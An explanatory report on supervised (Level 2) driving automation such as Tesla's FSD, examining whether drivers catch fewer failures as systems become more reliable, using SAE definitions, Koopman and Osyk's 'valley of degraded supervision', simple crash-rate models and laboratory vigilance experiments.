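# Can drivers safely supervise a self-driving system that rarely fails?

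## Supervised driving automation and what it asks of the driver

Supervised driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. Examples include Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually shortened to FSD, as well as Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. On many trips the driver has nothing to correct. A car may complete several hundred journeys without help, then fail to slow for a stop sign or a stationary lorry, leaving the driver a few seconds to brake. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and runs the thousandth. He doubts that any driver would be ready for it.

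If he is right, making such a system more reliable may not make the driver and car together safer to the same degree, and over some range it might even make them more dangerous. If he is wrong, every mistake engineers remove improves safety without an offsetting loss. The answer depends on how people behave when they have little to do at the wheel, and on how much time they have to act when the system fails.

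### Who has to notice a failure

The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a typical human driver could). The levels that matter here are 2, 3 and 4, and the most useful distinction between them is who has to notice that something has gone wrong.

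At Level 2 the system controls steering and speed together. It can recognise and respond to only some of the objects and events on a road, so the driver has to watch for all of them, check how the system handles each one, and take over at once when it does the wrong thing or nothing. SAE calls this supervising. Koopman points out that a Level 2 system does not have to warn anyone of a problem. BlueCruise, Super Cruise and FSD (Supervised) are all Level 2 systems.

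At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. The system must detect when it is reaching a limit and issue a request to take over. By SAE's definition it can then keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. The person must still respond to the request, and to obvious mechanical trouble such as a burst tyre. SAE compares the request to a fire alarm, which people notice without having watched it. At lower levels, the driver is not allowed to wait for an alert.

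At Level 4, the people in the car are passengers and do not have to notice anything. The system drives within set conditions, detects its own faults, and stops the car safely if it cannot continue. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example, and Božović (2026) uses them to explain the level in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

An SAE level describes how driving is divided between the human and the system, not how well the system drives. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the design is meant to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could determine it from outside. A prototype robotaxi that its maker intends for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 even while a test driver is ready to take over. Conversely, Koopman writes that an advanced Level 2 car may be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi and remain Level 2 because its maker still holds the human responsible.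 SAE rejects fractional levels because they blur that responsibility, but the industry uses them anyway. "Level 2+" usually means a system that also makes turns or stops at traffic lights, and City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports Chinese advertising for "L2.9". Even if engineers cut a Level 2 system's mistakes a hundredfold, the driver would have the same duty to supervise it.

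### What is on the road in late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-known product. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, a count that includes both subscribers and people who bought the software outright (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for*, 2026). At least twelve European Union countries allow it. Tesla sells it there as Tesla Assisted Driving, a name it adopted after Germany objected that the old one was misleading (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). In the United States, it is still called Full Self-Driving, with "(Supervised)" added.

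Tesla drivers still have to supervise the system, and will for a while yet. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, Tesla now aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the zones of its own taxi service. That service already shows that closely related software can operate at different automation levels. The Next Web's *Musk says the 'acid test' for Tesla's self-driving is sleeping* (2026) describes a fleet of about twenty cars in Austin, Texas, which began fully driverless rides in January 2026 on software that shares a code base with FSD (Supervised). Millions of privately owned Teslas run FSD (Supervised) at Level 2.

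BlueCruise and Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Hands-free driving is easy to mistake for a higher level of automation. Autotypos' *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*, a Greek guide to the SAE scale, warns that it still requires a driver. Drivers have to keep their eyes on the road, and a driver monitoring system, made up of sensors and warnings inside the car, checks that they do.

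Level 3 might have relieved drivers of constant watching, but the German manufacturers that brought it to market are backing away from it. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. The systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on approved German motorways. They also exposed the makers to liability for crashes, which at Level 2 stays with the driver. Bug's *Zašto razvoj autonomne vožnje preskače s razine 2 na razinu 4?*, a Croatian trade article, adds an engineering reason. A Level 3 car needs duplicate sensors, computers, brakes and steering in case one set fails, but a Level 2 car doesn't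 need full duplication because the driver is the backup. General Motors and Ford still plan Level 3 for motorways.

The arrangement that depends most on human watchfulness is also the one that is spreading. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had a Level 2 system. The paper gives this figure as background and did not measure it. The figure counts cars equipped with anything from plain lane-centring to systems that drive across a city, and it doesn't show how many miles people drive with the equipment switched on.

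### One failure, step by step

Suppose a Level 2 car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, or about 13.4 metres per second, and its software does not detect the sign. The car normally brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it would usually begin to slow about 36 metres before the line.

1. **The system errs.** The car passes the 36-metre point at full speed. The display still shows the automation as active and no tone sounds.

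2. **The driver sees the situation.** This takes more than having the eyes open and pointed forward. SAE divides the work into detecting an object, recognising it and classifying it, and a driver whose mind is elsewhere can stall at any of these.

3. **The driver understands that the system will not respond.** Someone driving by hand has no such step, since a driver who sees a stop sign simply brakes. Here the sign alone proves nothing, because the car has dealt with hundreds like it. What gives the failure away is an absence, a slowing that ought to have begun, and for a moment a car that will brake late looks just like a car that will not brake at all.

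4. **The driver decides what to do.** At a stop sign the choice is easy. With a lorry across the lane and another car close behind, the driver may have to choose between braking and swerving.

5. **The driver acts.** The foot has to reach the pedal, and the car then needs room. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops it in about 13 metres.

The car should begin to slow about 23 metres before the last point where hard braking can still stop it at the line, and it covers that distance in about 1.7 seconds. A driver who waits for proof that the system has failed must notice that the car isn't slowing and press the brake within that time. A driver who brakes on sight of every stop sign has longer, but loses much of the benefit of the automation. The speeds and braking rates are only illustrative, but the time pressure does not depend on their exact values. Koopman estimates that drivers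 take a fraction of a second at best to start responding to a visible hazard, and tens of seconds in complex situations that require thought. A fatal crash can develop during an uneventful automated drive in less time than that.

The stop sign is a case of *silent failure*, because the system neither detects the problem nor announces it. It would be an *announced limit* if the software detected, ahead of the junction, that it could not handle what was coming, and handed over with a message and a tone. Nkusi and colleagues build the same distinction into their driving simulator, where the warning comes four seconds before the automation switches off, or about 54 metres at 30 miles per hour. The warning prompts the second step and removes the third, because the driver no longer has to infer from the car's behaviour that help is not coming. A driver who looks up when the tone sounds still has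 to find the hazard and choose a response.

A Level 2 system can warn drivers without giving them any grace period. In SAE's example, the camera of a Level 1 lane-keeping feature fails, the message appears just as the feature disengages, and the driver must steer immediately. A Level 3 system, by definition, keeps driving for several seconds after the warning. No system at any level can announce a problem it has not detected. Better self-diagnosis lets a system announce some failures that would otherwise be silent, which helps the driver even if the car can handle no more situations than before.

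SAE uses "system failure" only for malfunctions, such as a broken camera, and excludes a Level 2 system's temporary lapses that come from the limits of its design. A working car that misses a stop sign may therefore not have had a system failure in SAE's sense. For safety, it is more useful to count as a failure any event in which the system would cause a dangerous situation, or fail to avoid one, unless the driver acted.

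### Reliable alone, or reliable together

With failure in that sense, two numbers describe what happens on the road. The *failure rate* is the number of failures per mile driven with the system on, whether or not the driver corrects them. The *miss rate* is the share of failures that the driver does not correct in time. If a system fails once in 1,000 miles and its driver misses one failure in 1,000, an uncorrected failure occurs once in a million miles:

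failure rate × miss rate = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per mile

The *combined crash rate* is the number of crashes per mile for the driver and system together. This product gives the part of that rate caused by system failures, assuming for simplicity that every uncorrected failure ends in a crash. In practice some do not, such as when a car runs a stop sign at an empty junction. The combined rate also includes crashes with other causes, such as a collision caused by another motorist.

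The miss rate is only partly a measure of the driver's attentiveness. Koopman distinguishes limitations, which a driver can foresee and prepare for, from misbehaviours, such as a sudden swerve that no ordinary person could correct in time. A car prone to sudden swerves has a high miss rate even with an excellent driver. The miss rate can therefore change with the driver, the system or the ways the system fails.

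How well drivers supervise a car depends partly on what they believe about it. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) describes *trust calibration* as bringing trust into line with what the system can actually do. A driver who expects one failure in 100,000 miles from a car that fails once in 1,000 has *overtrust*. Drivers can also trust the system too little and override it when it was about to do the right thing.

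"Reliable on average" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the machine alone seldom fails, or that machine and driver together seldom crash. Suppose one car fails every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one failure in 10,000, while another fails every million miles and its driver misses one in ten. Both pairs have one uncorrected failure every ten million miles, so they are equally safe by that measure. Without their drivers, the first car would have a thousand times as many uncorrected failures per mile as the second.

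Tesla publishes figures of both kinds. In the release notes for version 15 of FSD (Supervised), which began to reach customers in November 2026, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate", according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). A critical intervention is a takeover judged necessary to prevent a crash or a serious traffic violation, so the rate concerns how often the system makes such errors, not how often drivers fail to step in. Tesla's safety page gives the number of miles between major collisions with the system on. The Next Web correctly objects that this number describes cars with an attentive human at the wheel, not the software driving alone.

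The two meanings require different records. To measure the machine, investigators have to log every takeover, judge what the car would have done without it, and also count the failures that no driver caught. To measure the driver and machine together, they need crash and mileage data, plus a fair comparison group of people driving by hand on similar roads. Neither record alone gives the miss rate, which requires knowing that a failure occurred and seeing what the driver did next. That is fairly simple in a simulator, where the experimenter causes the failure, but much harder in traffic, where a failure the driver corrects may leave no trace beyond a tap on the brake.

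## Why rarer failures can weaken supervision, and when that raises the crash rate

### A crash and an old argument

Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained people to take over when a test car made a mistake. In the autumn of 2025, he was driving his children through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area, using FSD (Supervised) in his Tesla. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and within seconds the car hit a concrete wall. The children were unhurt, but Krikorian had a concussion and the car was a write-off.

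Krikorian (2026), in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, argues that the danger comes from how well the system usually works. He writes that a machine that fails constantly keeps its supervisor alert and one that never fails needs no supervisor, but one that almost never fails still needs a supervisor and gives that person little reason to pay attention. His car had driven for three years without a serious mistake. He first used FSD only on motorways, then tried it on a local road, where it worked well enough that using it became a habit. Before the crash, he had his hands on the wheel and did not think he was complacent. He also writes that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after automation hands back control, several times longer than the 1.7 seconds available in the stop-sign example.

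Krikorian's crash is weak evidence for the argument. His memory of it is hazy, one of his sons supplied part of the account, and he says he does not know enough to blame Tesla's software. He may have reacted too late to a real failure, the failure may have happened too fast for any driver to correct, or his own steering may have put the car into the wall. Carscoops, reporting on the essay, also notes that the stage when drivers must supervise a mostly reliable system may be unavoidable, because developers improve the technology by using it on real roads.

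The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), writing about people who supervise automated industrial processes. As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her point, automating the routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi restate the irony in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), arguing that the more the automation can do, the less prepared the operator is to step in when it matters most.

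Operators can lose awareness of the situation within minutes, while their skill fades over months or years. An experienced driver in the first week with FSD still has all their skill but may stop watching the road during a long, dull trip. After five years of supervising, the same driver might notice a hazard promptly but handle an emergency swerve badly.

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on how operators keep track of what is happening around them, described an "automation conundrum" in 2017. As engineers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a review of later research, reports that reliable automation can make people complacent, so that they monitor less, while a higher level of automation can leave them unsure what the system is doing. FSD has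 changed in both respects, since it now handles more of the trip and, by Tesla's account, makes fewer serious mistakes.

The American non-profit research organisation MITRE (2021) concluded that human drivers cannot provide a reliable backup for automated vehicles. It attributes the problem to Level 3 but describes a person who must monitor the system. Under SAE's definitions, that description fits Level 2 or a test driver in a prototype.

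Bainbridge and Endsley give reasons to expect drivers to miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. The crash rate can still fall if failures become rare enough to more than offset the higher miss rate.

### The valley of degraded supervision

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue that a developer who wants to show that testing a prototype on public roads is safe has to establish that its trained supervisor is alert enough to respond in time and competent enough to respond well. The developer also has to show that the car fails in a pattern that a person can supervise. A low failure rate is not enough to show this, because the supervisor's performance depends on how often, and in what way, the car fails.

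They treat the car and its supervisor as one system. One part of that system's observed failure rate is the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures the supervisor misses. They then describe five stages as the automation matures.

1. The car fails every few seconds in a dangerous way. The supervisor should end the test and send the car back to its developers, who should never have put it on a public road.

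2. The car fails fairly often but works, or errs harmlessly, most of the time. Another failure is likely within seconds or minutes, so the supervisor tends to stay alert. The main risks are that the supervisor chooses or carries out the wrong response, and eventually gets tired.

3. The car fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus, then respond late or wrongly because they have lost track of the situation. Failures are still common enough to be dangerous but too rare to keep anyone attentive. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision".

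4. The car fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures. Even a fairly disengaged driver may then be good enough, provided the warning comes early. Koopman and Osyk liken this stage to Level 3 as manufacturers envisage it.

5. The car essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how well they would do.

The supervisor becomes less dependable from the first stage to the last. The valley is where the car and supervisor together perform worst. Safety recovers by the last stage because so few failures remain, even though the supervisor is likely to be least dependable then.

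Between the third stage and the fourth, failures become rarer and the car warns the driver of a larger share of them. A manufacturer that cut failures by the same amount without improving the car's ability to detect them could leave its customers in the valley for longer.

Koopman and Osyk drew their curves from hypothetical figures. In one version, supervisors lose effectiveness quickly, and over some range of reliability the supervised car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. In the other, supervisors stay more effective, and testing can remain acceptably safe. This valley in safety is therefore possible, but depends on how quickly supervisors lose effectiveness. Koopman and Osyk advise tightening training and alertness checks as a prototype moves from immature to moderately mature, when a developer might be tempted to relax them.

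They suggest that a similar analysis could apply to production cars. Tesla owners aren't trained to supervise and have no employer to limit their shifts, so they may lose effectiveness faster than test drivers. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and can use it only on easy roads. But Krikorian went from using it on motorways to using it on residential streets. A driver who trusts the system enough to use it in harder places encounters more failures per mile, which can offset some of the engineers' improvements even if the driver stays attentive.

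### The condition for a backfire

With *f* for the failure rate, *m* for the miss rate and *C* for the rate of crashes that system failures cause, the product given earlier becomes

C = f × m

Suppose an update reduces the failure rate from f₁ to f₂. Once drivers have got used to the new version, their miss rate has moved from m₁ to m₂. The crash rate rises only if

m₂ / m₁ > f₁ / f₂

If an update halves the number of failures, the crash rate rises only if drivers become more than twice as likely to miss each one. If it cuts failures tenfold, the crash rate rises only if they become more than ten times as likely. A smaller rise in the miss rate offsets part of the improvement, but the crash rate still falls.

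The share of failures that drivers miss, m, cannot exceed 1, so the crash rate C cannot exceed the failure rate f. Once the new version's failure rate is lower than the old version's crash rate, the new version must be safer, even if the driver misses every failure.

A driver can't miss more than 100% of failures, so how badly an improvement in the car can backfire depends on how many the driver was already missing. A driver who misses one failure in 10,000 could become up to 10,000 times worse, but one who misses one in five can become only five times worse. For the second driver, cutting the car's failure rate sixfold would reduce crashes however complacent the driver became. If version 15 of FSD (Supervised) cut the failure rate 25-fold, as Tesla claims, extra complacency could cancel the gain if Tesla's drivers had been missing one failure in 10,000, but not if they had been missing more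 than 4%.

An invented example shows how a valley can arise.

| System | Failure rate (f) | Miss rate (m) | Crash rate (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| Middling | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 1 per 200,000 miles |
| Mature | 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

Between the early and middling systems, failures become 100 times rarer but drivers become 500 times more likely to miss each one, so crashes become five times more frequent. Between the middling and mature systems, failures again become 100 times rarer, but the miss rate can't rise another 500-fold. It rises tenfold, so the crash rate falls to a tenth. If drivers were missing half of all failures, the middling system would have to fail 50 times less often just to match the early system's crash rate.

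The result depends heavily on the first miss rate in the table. The early system's driver misses only one failure in 10,000. If that driver had missed one in 100, the early system would have crashed once every 10,000 miles, and the middling system would have been 20 times safer. A better system can therefore make driving more dangerous only if people supervised the worse one very well.

The middling system in the table is more dangerous than the early one, but whether it is more dangerous than driving by hand depends on the crash rate for driving by hand, which the table does not include. If people driving by hand crashed once every 500,000 miles, the middling system would be more dangerous than no automation and the other two would be safer. If they crashed once every 100,000 miles, all three would be safer. C also leaves out any benefit from the automation. A car that fails at stop signs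 may still prevent some collisions that a drowsy or distracted human would have had.

### A driver who weighs effort against risk

The miss rate can rise because drivers get bored, but also because watching takes effort, and a sensible person may put in less of it when there are fewer failures to catch. A small model illustrates how much the second reason could matter. Its equations are chosen for simplicity and may not describe real drivers.

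Suppose a driver chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into each mile of supervision. Each unit costs *c* in tiredness, tedium and other things the driver would rather be doing. The share of failures missed is exp(−ke), where *k* measures how much difference attention makes. With no effort the driver misses everything, and each extra unit removes the same proportion of the misses that remain. An uncorrected failure costs the driver a loss *L*. The total expected cost per mile is

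c × e + f × L × exp(−ke)

The driver keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it saves, which happens when c = k × f × L × exp(−ke). Since exp(−ke) is the miss rate, it follows that

m = c / (kfL)

and, multiplying both sides by f,

C = c / (kL)

The crash rate, c/(kL), doesn't depend on the failure rate. Suppose it is one in a million miles. A driver whose car fails every 1,000 miles then misses one failure in 1,000. If the same driver has a car that fails every 100,000 miles, he misses one in ten. Both cars crash once in a million miles, but the driver is still better off with the second, because keeping the risk at that level takes much less effort.

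This continues until the car fails once in a million miles, when the driver's best level of effort reaches zero. From then on m stays at 1, so C equals f and every further improvement to the car makes the road safer.

A driver with accurate beliefs therefore cancels out the improvement in this model, but never does worse than that. Overtrust changes the result. Suppose the driver believes failures are *r* times rarer than they are. The driver then plans for a failure rate of f/r, and both the miss rate and the crash rate are r times higher, as long as m stays below 1:

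C = r × c / (kL)

With r = 5, the crash rate rises from one per million miles to one per 200,000. A constant amount of overtrust multiplies the crash rate of every version of the car by the same factor, so an improvement can backfire here only if r grows as the car gets better.

Supervision might well weaken as failures become rarer, because drivers have fewer failures to learn from. If failures occur at random, someone who drives 5,000 miles in a car that fails every 100 miles on average will see about 50 of them. Over the same distance, about 61% of drivers will see no failures in a car that fails every 10,000 miles, and 99.5% will see none in a car that fails every million miles. Most drivers of the 10,000-mile car therefore can't tell from their own experience whether they have that car or one that is a hundred times more reliable.

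A software update can change the failure rate overnight, but drivers' habits take longer to change. Just after an update that makes failures rarer, drivers may still be watching as carefully as before, so the crash rate may be lower than it will be a few months later. After an update that introduces a new fault, the crash rate may be higher at first than it will be later, because drivers formed their habits on a more reliable version.

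The exact cancellation comes from the exponential formula. If instead m = 1/(1 + ke), the first bit of effort does the most good, and the same calculation gives

C = √(cf / (kL))

A hundredfold cut in failures then makes the driver and car together ten times safer, as long as the driver makes some effort. But if half-hearted watching catches almost no failures and only real concentration catches many, crashes can become more frequent as failures become rarer, even when the driver knows exactly how reliable the car is. The relationship between effort and detection therefore matters as much as the driver's beliefs about the car's reliability, and only experiments can establish what that relationship is.

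L is the loss as the driver sees it, so a driver who gives little weight to injuring a pedestrian will watch less than society would want. If a driver monitoring system can enforce a minimum level of real attention, m has an upper limit, and once m reaches it, further cuts in f reduce crashes proportionally.

The most similar published model is about hiring. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less incentive to stay attentive as an AI assistant improves, so a better algorithm can make the combined results worse. He then ran a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately. Those with the poorer AI spent more time on the CVs and were less likely to accept its choice automatically, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.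 The experiment did not involve a moving car or any danger to the person who stopped paying attention, and L is presumably far larger for a driver than for a recruiter.

*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2018) combines trust in the automation with risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept. That would also give a constant crash rate, but it assumes that drivers have a target level of risk. In the effort model, the constant rate results from the trade-off without any such target.

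People driving ordinary cars might also become less careful around automated vehicles. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) contains a game-theoretic model in which they take less care as automated vehicles become more numerous and more careful. In the model, collisions between the two kinds of vehicle first become less likely, then slightly more likely once automated vehicles make up over 70% of traffic.

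### When the remaining failures are harder to catch

Engineers usually fix the common and obvious failures first, so the remaining ones may be stranger or faster, whereas the argument so far has treated all failures as alike. MITRE notes that perception systems in automated vehicles tend to fail unpredictably, which makes their failures hard to prepare for.

Suppose a car has 1,000 easy failures per million miles, of which the driver misses one, and ten hard failures, of which the driver misses five. If each missed failure causes a crash, the car crashes six times per million miles. When engineers eliminate every easy failure, the crash rate falls to five, but the share of failures the driver misses rises from about 0.6% to 50%. The driver is as good at supervising as before, and the share rises because only the hard failures remain.

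Removing easy failures therefore raises the average miss rate but cannot by itself raise the crash rate. The crash rate rises only if drivers also get worse at catching the hard failures. If the driver in the example began to miss seven out of ten hard failures because there were fewer reminders to stay alert, the crash rate would be seven per million miles, higher than before the fix. Readers of a study that reports only the average miss rate could not tell whether drivers had become worse at catching hard failures.

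A supervisor can become less effective even if its attention never lapses. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a vehicle with a learning controller and a separate automatic safety monitor that triggers emergency action when it detects danger. Further training of the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, because a growing share of the remaining hazards were kinds it could not handle. In some cases training made the controller safer on its own but the vehicle as a whole less safe. If the monitor's ability to catch each kind of hazard stays the same, this can happen only when training adds hazards that the monitor misses while removing a larger number that it would have caught. A software update could have the same effect in a car supervised by a human driver, even if the driver always paid attention.

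### When the driver makes things worse

According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an error can be caught only if it is detectable, the overseer is able to recognise it, and the available intervention works. A driver who watches closely can therefore still fail at the last step, for example by swerving when braking would have been enough. That counts towards the miss rate, since the failure still ends badly.

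They also warn that human intervention introduces its own risks. A driver may take over when nothing is wrong, for example by braking hard for a pedestrian whom the car was about to avoid, and cause a collision. The formula C = f × m leaves out such crashes. Including them means adding the rate of needless takeovers multiplied by the share that end in a crash. This term weakens the case for a backfire, because drivers who trust a more reliable car probably make fewer needless takeovers, which may offset some of the harm from missing real failures.

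Research on decision aids suggests that people often overrule them needlessly. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes studies of radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which people working with an accurate AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. It cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems* on why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. In-Mind's explanation is that people underestimate the system, want to feel useful, and override advice they should have followed, which is close to the opposite of complacency.

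That paper concerns a different comparison from the one needed to show the valley, though its title could suggest otherwise. Suppose an AI reads 80% of scans correctly, a radiologist 60%, and the two together 70%. The pair does worse than the AI alone but better than the radiologist alone. The valley exists only if the pair does worse with the 80% system than with some less accurate one. Similarly, *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, is about how efficiently people use a diagnostic aid as it becomes more useful. Their performance can improve even as it falls further below the best achievable level.

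In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a fraud-detection task and told some of them how reliable their software was. Only those who believed it to be 100% reliable followed it systematically. On this evidence, people also defer less when they know a system can be wrong, and they keep using their own judgement, as Level 2 requires of a driver.

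That result may not apply to driving, because a fraud analyst has to decide every case and has time to do so.

A driver accepts the car's decisions thousands of times an hour by doing nothing, and has a second or two to override one. Starke and Baber's participants also read the system's reliability as a written figure, whereas a driver learns it mostly from miles driven without a failure.

Only testing can therefore show whether the miss rate rises fast enough to outweigh the fall in failures. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' advice to evaluate people and algorithms together, with the technology performing well, moderately and badly. The moderate condition is essential for supervised driving. Comparing only the early and mature systems in the invented table would show that crashes had halved, but not that they had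 risen fivefold in between.

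## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable machines

People who watch for rare signals get worse at it as the watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s, after British radar operators began to miss enemy submarines about half an hour into a watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews later studies that found the same decline. It can occur however reliable the equipment is, so it does not by itself show that people supervise a machine less well when it is more reliable. To test that, an experimenter has to control how often the machine fails and count how many failures people catch.

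### Four gauges and an imperfect monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, the best known of this kind. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 non-pilots used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel supply, and supervised an automatic routine that monitored the aircraft's systems. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes in more detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

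The routine watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from the middle of its scale. Usually the routine detected the shift, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a shift, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. These were silent failures, visible only from the pointer. The researchers told participants that the routine was not completely reliable, but told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

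For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every ten-minute period, and for the other half it caught nine (56.25%). For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the researchers found no difference in performance between the constant and variable groups. In every later ten-minute block, people with the variable routine caught significantly more failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For comparison, Gouraud and colleagues report a rate of over 70% for participants who monitored the gauges by hand. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

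Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. When a device always behaves the same way, people form a view of it early on and stop questioning that view. They are less likely to do this with a device that works well for ten minutes and poorly for the next ten.

Within the constant group, the researchers were surprised to find no significant difference in miss rates between people whose routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions and people whose routine caught 56.25%. The experiment therefore did not show that people supervise a more reliable machine less well, though later accounts sometimes obscure this. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), for example, write in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that complacency in the 1993 experiments was greatest when reliability was both constant and high. There were presumably only about six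 people at each constant level, so the first experiment could easily have missed a real difference. But if the miss rates really were equal, the more reliable routine was also safer, because it left people two failures to catch every ten minutes instead of seven.

In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. The poor detection in the first experiment therefore seems to come from competition for attention, whereas a driver supervising a Level 2 car officially has only one task.

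Phones and passengers can distract drivers, but even a driver with nothing else to do may be thinking about something other than the road. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates that people's minds wander from what they are doing between 24% and 60% of the time. They also describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler of pilots on approach to landing. The pilots were more likely to think about unrelated matters when more of the flying was automated and they had nothing to do, although they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight.

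In another, more reassuring experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people alternated between ten minutes of doing all three tasks by hand and ten minutes with one of them automated. A comparison group of six never had a task automated and did an unrelated task during those periods instead. When the 18 went back to manual control, they showed no lasting loss of performance. They were less good at noticing small lapses that the researchers had built into the automation. Afterwards, they reported half of the lapses in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and a quarter in the fuel task, though they may have noticed others and forgotten them. Over periods this short, people seem to lose track of the automation well before they lose the skill to do its task by hand.

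### Watching for a single failure

Two failures every ten minutes is too many to represent a machine that rarely fails. In a 1996 study by Molloy and Parasuraman, people had to detect a single failure. How long they watched and how complex the work was both affected whether they caught it.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tracked the eye movements of 73 people as they supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes. It overlooked one target (a miss) and once reported a target that was not there (a false alarm). Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm.

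Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found the same asymmetry in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. People overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. In a car, a miss would be driving through a stop sign, and a false alarm would be braking hard for nothing. A driver can feel the needless braking, but has to notice that the car has not slowed for the sign. Drivers who reliably deal with needless braking may therefore be much worse at catching a missed stop sign.

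Participants in the experiment with a near-perfect system trusted it less after they caught a failure and more after they missed one. The second result is worrying because when a car runs a stop sign at an empty junction, nothing bad happens, so the driver may miss the failure and think the car handled the junction well.

Sibley and colleagues gave everyone the same near-perfect system, so their results cannot show whether people would have caught a larger share of failures in a less reliable one. Foroughi and colleagues had 96 participants monitor several displays whose automation was right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time, under light and heavy workloads. People caught fewer failures when they were busier, but their detection rate was mostly the same at all three levels of reliability. Raising reliability from 70% to 95% cuts errors to a sixth, so the miss rate would have had to rise sixfold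 to cancel the gain. However, each participant watched displays of differing reliability side by side and may have formed one opinion of the whole set, so the result may not apply to drivers, who usually supervise one car.

Other experiments did find that people supervise less well as failures become rarer. Merritt and colleagues describe one in which participants caught a larger share of failures when the automation was less reliable, although even then they did worse than people doing the job by hand. Gouraud and colleagues cite work by Manly on a simpler task, in which people see a stream of signals and must respond differently to an occasional one. People detected a smaller share of these occasional signals when they were rarer.

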